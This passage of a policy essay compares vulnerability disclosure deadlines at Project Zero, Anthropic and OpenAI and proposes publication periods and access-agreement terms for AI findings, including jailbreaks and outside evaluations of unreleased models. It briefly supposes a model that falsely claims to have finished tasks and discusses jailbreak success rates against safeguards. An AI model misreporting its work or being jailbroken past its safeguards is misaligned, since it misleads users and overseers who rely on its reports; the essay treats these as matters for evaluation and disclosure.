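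Anthropic explains that older policies assumed people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. AI models can now help write fixes, and if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. In the economic model, this means that repairs cost less and secrecy is more dangerous, and both changes favour a shorter period. In the invented example above, the best day for a patch would move from day 45 to about day 22 if repairs cost a quarter as much, and to about day 11 if the daily harm also quadrupled.

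Silvanovich also cites rediscovery, and she adds that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. Both sides can automate a deadline that is always the same number of days.

Neither organisation has published a rate of rediscovery. Anthropic says it is seeing a higher rate but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the true rate is closer to 10% a year or 90%. An increase is easy to believe, because many people now use the same few models to search the same code. There is much less support for choosing 30 days rather than 45 or 60.

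A high rate doesn't justify early publication on its own either. Users are usually safer with a 43% chance that one other person has found a flaw than when every attacker can read about it. Publishing sooner helps only if the earlier date makes the vendor patch sooner or lets users protect themselves, so it matters a lot whether vendors can meet the new deadlines.

From 2019 to 2021, Apple, Microsoft, Adobe and Samsung each took more than 60 days on average to fix flaws reported by Project Zero. Linux was the only vendor in the table to average less than 30. At that pace, a 30-day deadline would make a large share of flaws public before they were fixed, though vendors now have AI tools that may make them much faster.

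The vendors that Project Zero consulted objected mainly that an immediate change could harm users by giving attackers details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also raised the risks of misplaced priorities and of vendors giving up, as described earlier. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has short-term benefits, so Project Zero chose to shorten the period in stages. Vendors get 81 days' notice of the first cut and another 11 months before the second. This is sensible because the results at 60 days will show whether 30 is realistic. But Project Zero has already set the date of the second cut, and it didn't say in the announcement what results would make it postpone that cut.

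Anthropic's plan gives vendors less of a transition. Its deadline for the most serious flaws drops from 90 days to 30 in a single step, about six weeks after the announcement. In return, the company offers some help, including a suggested patch or other defence with each report where possible. It also lets vendors negotiate when a flaw is in hard-to-update systems such as critical infrastructure.

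The two policies treat severity differently. Project Zero gives every flaw the same period, since a flaw's severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find it. Anthropic has a good reason to want faster repairs for worse flaws, because expected harm depends on the damage as well as the chance of discovery. But under Anthropic's policy, a vendor can gain 15 days by arguing that a flaw is less serious than the finder thinks. This would be a bigger problem for AI findings, because finders and developers have no settled scale for rating them.

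Silvanovich and Anthropic also disagree about whether to keep withholding details after a patch comes out. Silvanovich considers a further wait meaningless because attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, before it shares full technical details. The wait may stop less capable attackers, but Project Zero is right that customers shouldn't treat those 30 days as safe.

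More reports also mean less time for each one. Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that Glasswing, an Anthropic programme, had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. It described the maintainers of such projects, who are often volunteers, as overwhelmed. If a maintainer needs three days to fix a flaw and receives 20 reports on the same day, half will still be unfixed after 30 days. Anthropic says it will keep agreeing a sustainable pace with maintainers before it sends many reports to one project. A publication rule for AI should include a similar promise, since an automated search for jailbreaks can also produce hundreds of results in a day.

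Finders don't always keep to their own deadlines. Anthropic disclosed that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still not public more than 90 days after it had reported them, which was past its deadline. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. This was kind to the maintainers, but vendors learn from such delays how seriously to take the next deadline.

### The cost of decisions made in ignorance

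These models and policies mainly account for the harm attackers do and the effort repairs take. Keeping an AI finding secret also does harm even when there is no attacker, because people go on making decisions they would make differently if they knew about it.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model often invents details when it summarises medical records, and that 20 hospitals a week sign a one-year contract for a product built on it. About 86 hospitals will sign during a 30-day confidential period and about 257 during a 90-day one. If one in ten would have chosen differently after reading the finding, the longer period leads to about 17 more unwanted contracts. Those hospitals may be stuck with the product long after the evaluator publishes.

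Hospitals sign such contracts all year, so this harm grows steadily. Other decisions happen on a single day, as when a legislature votes on an AI bill, a regulator stops accepting comments, or a developer releases a model's weights and can't take them back. If the vote is on day 40, legislators can use a finding published after 30 days but not one published after 45. After the vote, another month of secrecy may do very little further harm.

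The economic model can include this with one more term. If D(T) is the expected cost of decisions that people make without the finding before day T, society's total cost becomes:

C(t) + H(t, T) + D(T)

D(T) can only grow as the confidential period gets longer, so it is always a reason to publish earlier. It is usually small compared with H for a security bug, but for a misleading safety claim it may be almost all of the harm, because no attacker is waiting to use the information.

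A false finding can also lead people to make bad decisions, so the developer still needs a short time to check it. But most of the benefit of checking probably comes in the first few weeks, while the harm from keeping people uninformed continues to grow.

It is better to set a standard length before anyone knows what the findings will be, and to make it short enough that a finding rarely stays confidential throughout an important decision. Choosing each date according to upcoming decisions would make good use of the information, but the finder could then be accused of timing publication to influence a vote or damage a product launch. For a model release, which is the most predictable of these events, the rule can define the period in advance as the shorter of a fixed number of days and the time left before release.

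### When models change faster than the deadline

A software product usually changes little while a finder waits to publish, but AI developers replace their models much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February. If a finder had reported a problem with Opus 4.5 on the day it came out, a 90-day deadline would have expired on 22 February, after both newer models came out. A 60-day deadline would have expired on 23 January, before either came out.

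By the time the finding about Opus 4.5 came out, the developer could have said it concerned an old model. Readers would not know whether newer models had the same problem, and the finder might not either. But many customers would still be using the old model, since companies often build products on a particular version and take months to switch.

The finder can reduce this problem by repeating the test on each new version before publication. If the flaw is still there, the finding becomes stronger, because the developer has released another model with a problem it knew about. The original deadline should stay the same, because otherwise a developer that releases a model every two months could restart a 90-day clock indefinitely.

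Capability measurements go out of date in a different way. Suppose the length of the tasks a developer's best model can complete doubles every D days. T days after the evaluator measures that length, it will be 2^(T/D) times the measured value.

| Time for the ability to double (assumed) | Growth during 30 days of secrecy | Growth during 90 days of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
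| 60 days | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

If the ability doubles every 60 days, a result published after 90 days describes a model with about a third of the ability of the current one. A government that prepared for the published figure would underestimate the current threat. If progress becomes twice as fast, the finder has to halve the confidential period to keep the growth during it the same. The problem is worse for an unreleased model, because the public has no newer version to test and time spent agreeing the text with the developer makes the result even older.

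Faster AI progress affects the best confidential period differently for different flaws. If AI tools do more of a developer's engineering, the developer can fix ordinary bugs sooner, so the deadline for those can be shorter. Stronger safeguards against jailbreaks may not arrive any faster, because each new model may need another round of testing. A more capable model can also do more damage when its safeguards fail, which makes both keeping a jailbreak secret and publishing it more dangerous. It therefore isn't clear that faster progress shortens the best period for jailbreaks.

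### Lengths for AI findings

The following periods would be a reasonable starting point. They run from the day the finder sends a complete report.

| Finding | Confidential period | Main reason for the length |
|---|---|---|
| Security bug in the product | 45 days, with a planned reduction to 30 | The developer can repair its own servers without waiting for users |
| Jailbreak | 90 days for the method | Several developers need time to respond, and users can't protect themselves |
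| Tendency of the model | 30 days | The developer needs to repeat the test, but users may be relying on the model |
| Dangerous capability | 30 days for the result, or until release if that is sooner | Others need time to prepare, and the result soon goes out of date |
| Wrong safety claim | 10 working days | The developer only has to check the evidence and reply |

The 45-day period for security bugs follows Project Zero and Anthropic toward shorter deadlines, but it is longer than their shortest. Most AI developers run their main products on their own servers, so they can start protecting users as soon as a fix is ready. They also have better access to AI engineering tools than almost any other company. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that 45 days is too short for a bug in its own website when it expects volunteers to fix serious bugs in 30 days.

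The 90-day period is harder to defend for jailbreaks. Attackers may find the same method during that time, and several developers will probably block the reported prompts much sooner. But a shorter deadline is unlikely to produce a lasting fix, and the finder can still announce within the first few weeks that the safeguards fail. If developers begin to fix the underlying weaknesses faster, or if evidence shows that attackers usually know the methods already, 90 days will be too long.

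Thirty days should be enough for a developer to repeat a well-described test of a model's behaviour. Retraining the model would take much longer, but users who could check its work gain nothing if publication waits until then. For dangerous capabilities, the 30 days apply only to the result, not to the prompts and tools used to produce it. For a disputed safety claim, ten working days would give the developer time to consult the staff who wrote the document containing it and answer in writing.

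Whoever maintains the rule should review these lengths every six months and collect the evidence Project Zero and Anthropic have not published. Developers can best measure rediscovery, because they receive reports from many finders and can see when two describe the same flaw. If developers tell finders about these duplicates, the rate is easy to estimate. Suppose finders keep 40 flaws secret for 90 days each, about 10 years in total, and other people report five of those flaws during that time. Dividing 5 by 10 gives a λ of about 0.5, or a roughly 40% chance that a given flaw is rediscovered within a year. The true chance would be higher, since attackers don't report what they find.

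## Write the rules for extension and early release

Any confidential period will be too short or too long for some findings. A developer may finish a repair two days late, or attackers may already be using a flaw when the finder reports it. Software security policies handle such cases with exceptions, but every exception also gives someone a way to move the publication date for bad reasons.

### Exceptions in software security

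Finders most often extend a deadline when the vendor has nearly finished its patch, as Google (2015) did with its 14-day grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero (2019) counted up to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and the team published 60 without a patch. Without the grace period, Project Zero might have published up to 238 more flaws before their patches were ready, though some vendors would have hurried to meet the deadline.

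A vendor can abuse a grace period by planning from the start to release its fix on day 104. From 2019 to 2021, Microsoft used the grace period for 15 of the 80 flaws it fixed and Apple for 7 of 84, while all other vendors together used it 12 times. Schoen suspects that Microsoft relied on it because it releases security patches once a month. If so, Microsoft got extra time because of a schedule it had chosen.

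Policies set a shorter deadline when attackers are already using a flaw. Google allows seven days, because attackers compromise more devices each day that the public doesn't know about the flaw. It accepts that seven days may be too short for a patch, but thinks the vendor can publish advice in that time, such as switching off the affected service. This exception depends on evidence that outsiders often can't see. A finder who wants to publish early can exaggerate the evidence, and a vendor can deny the attacks. Finders can also be too lenient. Project Zero lists ten reports whose deadlines it extended. Four concerned flaws under the seven-day rule, and of those, one stayed confidential for 23 days and the other three for about 100.

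A finder may also publish early if the details are already public, since further silence would mainly keep defenders from learning them. Judging how much has come out is difficult. A rumour that a flaw exists helps attackers much less than a description of it, but an impatient finder could treat the two alike. A vendor can also reveal a flaw by accident. Project Zero considers a public change to a program's source code usually equivalent to disclosure, even if the vendor doesn't mention security.

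Hardware has received the longest extensions. Spectre and Meltdown were processor design flaws that let programs read data they should not have been able to reach. SecurityWeek reported that Project Zero kept them confidential for 216 days because of the "complex nature of the vulnerability and mitigations". The companies had agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, but a leak forced them to publish on 3 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*.

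During those seven months, none of the companies told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. Intel later said it had seen no need to tell them because hackers had not exploited the flaws (Reuters, 2018). The extension gave chipmakers time for a difficult repair, but it also let the affected companies decide who else could prepare.

Anthropic's exception for hard-to-update systems also covers flaws that can't be fixed without changing a technical standard. These are real difficulties, but almost any vendor can argue that its product is hard to update.

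### Why Project Zero stopped asking whether a flaw was fixed

In November 2026, Project Zero announced shorter deadlines and removed the grace period and most other special cases. Silvanovich lists three remaining exceptions, which apply when attackers are using the flaw, others have published the details, or the vendor asks for publication. She says the team will still extend deadlines on rare occasions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

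The main reason was the work of negotiating with vendors over a growing number of reports. A grace period requires the finder to judge whether the vendor will meet its promised release date, and the 30 days for installing patches required both sides to agree that a patch had fixed the flaw.

Vendors also have more ways to protect users without repairing the code, such as temporarily switching off the part that contains the flaw. Silvanovich expects this to make "fixed" even harder to define. Deciding whether a flaw was fixed was already difficult for code that vendors keep on their own computers, because outsiders can't inspect it. Project Zero still plans to check whether flaws are fixed and tell people when they are not, but the result no longer affects the publication date.

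The new rule returns to the approach of the 2020 trial. Project Zero had replaced that approach after a year to guarantee users 30 days to install patches, but the team no longer thinks the guarantee protects users.

### Is a failure fixed at 2%?

AI developers usually have the kind of remedy that Silvanovich finds hard to classify. They can retrain a model so that it misbehaves less often, or add a filter that catches most bad outputs, but they can rarely show that the behaviour is gone.

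In a hypothetical example, a model falsely claims in 20% of trials that it has finished a task, and its developer retrains it to cut the rate to 2%. Someone who gives the model 20 tasks a week was being misled about four times a week, and is now misled about once every two and a half weeks. That is a big improvement, but the user may also stop checking the model's work. If people give the model a million tasks a day, it still produces 20,000 false reports daily. If use then grows tenfold, the total returns to 200,000, its level before the retraining.

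The same drop from 20% to 2% matters less if the percentages are a jailbreak's success rate. At 20%, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. At 2%, about 100 tries give nearly the same chance, 87%. A program can make 100 attempts quickly, so the retraining does little to stop a determined attacker unless the developer also blocks accounts that keep trying.

The finder and the developer may not agree that the rate is 2%. If each runs 50 trials on the retrained model, each has a 36% chance of seeing no failures and an 8% chance of seeing three or more. One could honestly report 0% and the other 6%. It takes 149 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The choice of prompts matters too, because a filter may catch the finder's original prompts and miss reworded ones. OpenAI's response to the training-data attack in 2023 had this weakness.

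A publication rule could define "fixed" in advance, for example as fewer than 1% failures in 500 trials with new prompts. This would prevent some arguments, but no single threshold suits both an occasional nuisance and a jailbreak that needs to work only once. A developer would also have a reason to stop improving the model once it reached the threshold.

It is better to keep the disclosure date unchanged and publish both failure rates, with the number of trials and the model version for each. Readers can then decide whether 2% is low enough for their purposes. A developer that cuts failures tenfold gets no more time than one that does nothing, but it does get a much better published result. That is probably enough incentive for a company that sells the model to people who read the results.

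The rule also has to cover failures that return in slightly different forms. Willis explained that under Project Zero's 2020 policy, the team added the details of an incomplete fix to the existing report and set no new deadline. A year later, Willis said the team treated variants, or close relatives of a reported flaw, the same way. Project Zero has since dropped its variant policy, but a rule for AI should keep something like it because anyone can reword a jailbreak in a minute. If each rewording started another 90 days, the finder might never be able to publish the method.

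### How Anthropic and OpenAI treat other companies' flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models to find flaws in software that other people maintain. They have chosen very different rules for disclosing those flaws.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines but leaves a lot of room to change them. A maintainer that is "engaged and making progress toward a fix" can get 14 more days on request. This is looser than Google's old grace period because the maintainer doesn't have to name a release date. The deadline for flaws that attackers are already using is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances and says it will explain its reasons as appropriate.

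Maintainers can also gain time by giving a vulnerability a lower severity rating, because Anthropic will generally accept their rating if the two sides disagree. Combined with an extension, a lower rating can turn 30 days into 59. There is a good argument for deferring to maintainers, who know best how people use their software, but they also benefit from a lower rating.

The new deadlines also don't apply to AI-found flaws that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings have. This gap could cover many flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November 2026, according to its public dashboard, and sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, though its own staff may have reviewed many of those.

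OpenAI sets no deadline. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it declines to commit to "strict publication timelines" and usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent. It can publish without consent in some cases, such as when attackers are using the flaw, the vendor is unreachable, or the vendor has not acted "with appropriate diligence". Because OpenAI decides when these exceptions apply, a vendor can't tell in advance whether three months of slow work will count as diligent, and it has no date to plan around.

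OpenAI wrote in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to resolve. Project Zero cited the same growth in reports as a reason for stricter deadlines. They disagreed partly because OpenAI worried about maintainers' time for difficult repairs, while Project Zero worried about its own time for negotiation and about attackers finding the same flaws.

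A case from OpenAI's work supports Project Zero's second worry. In 2026 OpenAI spent two months helping to handle two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The company Calif had found one of them with an OpenAI model, and the security company Wiz independently found both, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*. OpenAI then proposed that the people handling a flaw reconsider the timeline if attackers use it, somebody leaks it, a public patch reveals it, or stalled repairs put users at more risk. It was still asking maintainers and researchers how long flaws should stay confidential.

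Both companies also receive reports about their own products. On the reward platform HackerOne, Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose anything about a flaw, including that it exists, until they have written confirmation from the company. A researcher who agrees lets Anthropic control when the flaw is disclosed, which Anthropic doesn't let maintainers do when it reports flaws to them.

### Deadlines that their owner doesn't enforce

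In November 2026 Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for the serious flaws it had not published by its own 90-day deadline. Those flaws will have been confidential for more than 120 days when Anthropic publishes them. It did not say how many there were. As Zorz noted, the deadline it had already missed for these flaws was three times as long as the one it was about to adopt.

Anthropic had a humane reason to wait, since publishing many serious, unpatched flaws at once could have put a lot of people at risk. By early November it knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, about 12%. Anthropic also deserves credit for admitting the delay.

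A deadline influences a vendor only if the vendor believes the finder will publish. Project Zero has made this credible by publishing 60 unpatched flaws since 2015, about 3% of the total. If a finder extends the deadline whenever a vendor is late, it is back to publishing only when vendors consent, and the vendors that hurried to finish on time have gained nothing by it. Finders should therefore set only deadlines they are willing to enforce. A finder that would never publish 500 unpatched flaws on one day should send fewer reports at a time or set a longer deadline at the start.

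It also helps if the finder doesn't have to decide on the day whether to publish. Until 2020, individual Project Zero researchers chose when to open a report after its deadline had expired. Willis's 2020 policy made the opening automatic. An evaluator could do something similar by giving the finished text to a coordinator with instructions to publish it on the agreed date.

### Exceptions worth keeping for AI

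A rule for AI findings needs a few exceptions, mostly ones that depend on facts outsiders can check.

| Situation | Effect on the date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Every affected developer agrees to publish sooner | Publication on the agreed day | The finder and those developers |
| Someone else has published the details | The finder may publish the same details at once | The finder |
| The flaw is already causing serious harm | A public warning after seven days, with advice for users | The finder, after consulting a coordinator |
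| Publication on time would cause large-scale harm | One extension, of at most 90 days, to a new fixed date | A coordinator |
| The repair is nearly ready, or the developer rates the flaw as minor | None | Nobody |

Early publication by agreement has to require the consent of every affected developer. Otherwise, a company that had blocked a jailbreak could ask for publication while its competitors' models were still vulnerable to it.

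The exception for flaws already in use needs a narrower definition than it has in software. People try to jailbreak popular models all the time, and a model that deceives its users does so without any attacker, so the exception, read literally, would cover almost every finding. The finder should have evidence that the reported flaw is seriously harming people, such as by causing injuries or large financial losses. Even then, users can usually protect themselves with a warning and advice, and the method can stay private until its normal disclosure date.

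The case for keeping a grace period is strong in software, where vendors fixed 238 flaws during it, but weaker for AI. A developer that updates its own servers doesn't have to wait for a monthly release, and most findings about a model's behaviour have no final repair to wait for. If developers regularly need two more weeks for security bugs, whoever maintains the rule should lengthen the standard period for everyone to avoid arguing over each request.

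The long extension is the most open to abuse, but banning it would probably not work. Project Zero made exceptions for only ten of 2,103 reports, from five episodes, and it expects to make more even under its stricter policy. Somebody will eventually ask for an extension, so setting conditions in advance is safer. The extension should be available only when attackers could use the details to cause widespread harm, so it would never apply to a misleading safety claim. The developer should apply at least ten working days before the deadline, and the original date should stand if the coordinator hasn't agreed by then. Anyone who grants an extension should announce the new date and as much of the reason as they can without revealing the flaw. They should also make sure a government body that can warn defenders knows the details, which would have prevented US-CERT from being left uninformed about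 Spectre and Meltdown.

An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model would find it hard to refuse the developer's request for an extension. If the evaluator has no power to grant one, the developer gains little by pressing for it. Having a coordinator decide is slower than leaving the decision to the finder, who usually understands the flaw better. The coordinator may also make mistakes or defer too much to a large company, and for some AI findings no suitable coordinator exists yet. Until one does, the rule could name in advance an individual expert with no financial ties to either side.

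## Agree publication terms before testing an unreleased model

An evaluator of an unreleased model has to accept the developer's terms before it can test anything, whereas Project Zero can set its own date for publishing flaws it finds in a phone it has bought. If the access terms require the developer's consent to publication, publishing without that consent breaks the contract. A deadline for publishing findings about an unreleased model therefore has to be in the access agreement or in law.

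Most published evaluations already depend on some kind of agreement. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 came from partnerships with developers.

Government bodies may also need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). An institute that tests by invitation can't set a deadline for publishing findings on a model it never receives.

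### The terms evaluators have worked under

Some of METR's early agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the developer for review and approval. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text.

A power like this can distort the public record even if developers seldom use it. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluations find something serious. If developers block half of those 20, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10 (11%) contain a serious finding, while the true rate is 20%. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many reports are missing.

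METR got better terms for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Once the companies had approved the non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote one public report about all four. It sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments, but none of them had the right to approve the final text.

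Each company could still keep bad news from being published by redacting or anonymising any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

A company could also withdraw, without any announcement, at any time before it approved the use of its information. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay. Someone who reads about four companies therefore can't tell whether a fifth saw its private report and dropped out. METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced its decision to allow unannounced withdrawals and made it slower to contest redactions.

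Progress since then has been uneven. In July 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a trial review of what Anthropic had written in February about chemical and biological risks. Anthropic gave it the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. But Anthropic could veto or redact the review, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a report on a Japanese news site.

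METR again accepted a veto for its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR improved an experiment's method and made small wording changes after hearing from the company, but it changed none of its conclusions.

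This is good evidence that Anthropic behaved well on that occasion, but weaker evidence that a veto does no harm, because readers would be much less likely to hear about a review that Anthropic had blocked. Also, METR's reviewers had seen only the internal risk report and expected different terms for future work.

### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

On 15 October 2026, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced its terms for the METR team that works inside the company. Team members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The terms, which 春夏冬 describes in detail, divide outside evaluators into three levels.

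At the first level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow study, and the evaluator needs the company's approval to publish. At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain categories of information. At the third, the evaluator has access close to an employee's, with the same publication terms as the second. METR's embedded team is at the third level, and all of Anthropic's other outside evaluators are still at an earlier stage.

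The three levels show that access and the right to publish are separate. A developer could give an evaluator a desk and a laptop but keep a veto over publication, or it could show the evaluator very little and let it publish freely about that. An evaluator should negotiate the two separately and shouldn't treat generous access as compensation for a veto.

Even at the third level, Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged advice and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It withholds architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, and because it seldom matters for judging risk. If it does matter, staff can share it with explicit internal approval. The METR team works under an enforceable contract and separately from METR's other staff, which reduces the chance that one developer's secrets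 reach another.

Anthropic can't block METR's publications about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to one of them. If Anthropic applies a category too broadly, METR's main protection is that it can object in public. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR can also disclose how much access it actually had.

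The evaluator's right to object publicly to a cut is worth having, because a company that removes an embarrassing paragraph and calls it intellectual property then risks being challenged by the evaluator it invited. But readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the paragraph. A neutral person who could read it would be better able to judge whether it contained intellectual property.

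The wording also has to match across documents. In the announcement, Anthropic limited its redactions to narrow, predefined categories. Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) stated that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in that review. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, but "any non-public information" covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. An evaluator shouldn't rely on a developer's general announcement if a project's contract allows broader redactions.

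| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it redact? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, February–March 2026 | No, but it can withdraw unannounced before approving its facts | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR's review of 20 October 2026 | Yes | Any part |
| Anthropic's first level | Yes, by withholding approval | Whatever it makes a condition of approval |
| Anthropic's second and third levels | No | Information in predefined categories |

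OpenAI accepted the pilot's terms, so it has already allowed METR to publish a report about its internal models without approving the final text. It may go further, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company would do the same, according to a headline that 春夏冬 cites. That could mean matching Anthropic's access, its publication terms, or both. An evaluator negotiating with OpenAI could ask specifically for Anthropic's terms, with the pilot's as a minimum.

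### Confidentiality without an end date

All these terms govern whether a developer can remove something, but they do much less to limit how long it stays out. Anthropic's redaction categories, as 春夏冬 and EconoTimes describe them, have no expiry date. METR's pilot report also gave no expiry date for the facts that companies removed. A computing figure that Anthropic redacts in October 2026 could still be confidential in 2030, when it may be of only historical interest.

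METR's description of its confidentiality rules, current as of February 2026, has the same gap. Staff sort information into six levels, from public to restricted to a single project, but the description sets no date on which information moves to a less restricted level. Secrecy therefore continues until somebody decides to end it. Staff also give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming its developer even in conversations where everyone knows which company it is. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. These are sensible precautions against leaks, and a developer would have good reason to ask for them.

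Someone at the developer would have to decide to lift a redaction, and it is nobody's job to ask them to. The staff who approved it move on to the next model, and reviewing an old redaction takes time without benefiting the company. With an expiry date, the information becomes publishable even if everyone forgets about it, and the developer has to give a reason to keep it secret any longer.

METR has tried persuasion instead. In its October review, it recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information that the company had redacted from its risk report, according to 春夏冬. Earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) included a synopsis of what Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Readers of such reviews learn that something is missing and sometimes why, but the company still decides whether and when to publish it.

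### How long publication took

METR published on 19 May 2026, 64 days after the pilot's assessment window closed on 16 March. METR's October review appeared 97 days after 15 July, the last day covered by the risk report it examined. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says Anthropic published that report on 14 August, so the company took 30 of the 97 days and METR's review followed 67 days later.

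| Publication | Days counted from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 19 May | End of the assessment window, 16 March | 64 days |
| METR's first review of the August risk report, 20 October | Last day the risk report covers, 15 July | 97 days |
| The same review | Anthropic's publication of the risk report, 14 August | 67 days |
| METR's second review of the August risk report, 5 November | Last day the risk report covers, 15 July | 113 days |

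Two of the four delays are longer than Project Zero's current 90-day deadline, and all four are longer than the 60 days it will allow from February 2027. But Project Zero starts counting when it sends the vendor a finished report, while the delays here include the evaluator's analysis and writing. The closest equivalent to a software deadline in the pilot was the final seven days METR gave the companies, when they had the draft and knew the publication date, although they already knew much of the content from their private reports.

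METR can also finish quickly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's embedded staff ended their work on 29 October, and METR published its assessment on 5 November with Anthropic's redactions already made. Reviewing confidential material therefore doesn't have to take three months.

It matters little to readers, though, whether the evaluator or the developer used up the time. If the abilities of a developer's best model double every 60 days, as in one of the earlier examples, that model is about twice as capable after 64 days and three times as capable after 97. A reassuring verdict on July's models is therefore much weaker evidence about October's. Software deadlines limit only the vendor's time, because the finder has usually finished testing when the deadline period starts. An agreement about an unreleased model should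 limit the evaluator's time too, by setting the dates when testing ends and the draft is due.

### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal deadline. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed that summer, and Meta refused.

Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models have qualified outside evaluators test those models before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. After release, they give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

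The code also bars a developer from retaliating against those evaluators for publishing their findings if they meet certain conditions, such as following the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is six weeks, slightly less than CERT/CC's 45 days.

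This is in effect a disclosure deadline, and people drafting an access agreement could copy it. But it is part of the rules on monitoring models after release, so it doesn't give an evaluator of a purely internal model the right to publish, or even to see the model.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure by the developer. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report how far outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

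SB 53 does have a useful rule on redactions. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An agreement that sets an expiry date on redactions needs a similar duty to keep the unredacted version, since nobody can restore a passage that both sides have deleted.

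New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect at the start of 2027, closely follows California's law. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to give outsiders access to an unreleased model or sets a date when they can publish their findings.

In 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge is a step towards access, but a company could hire an evaluator, veto its report and still keep the pledge. An evaluator's freedom to publish findings on an unreleased model therefore depends mostly on its contract with the company.

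### A model clause

Suppose an evaluator is about to test an unreleased model in spring 2027. The following terms would set a deadline for publishing its findings. The dates are examples, and the periods are those proposed earlier for each kind of finding.

> 1. Testing ends on 12 April 2027. The evaluator will send the developer a draft by 26 April, even if the developer has not supplied everything it promised. The draft will list what is missing.
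> 2. The developer has until 10 May to point out errors and mark passages for redaction. The evaluator decides which corrections to accept.
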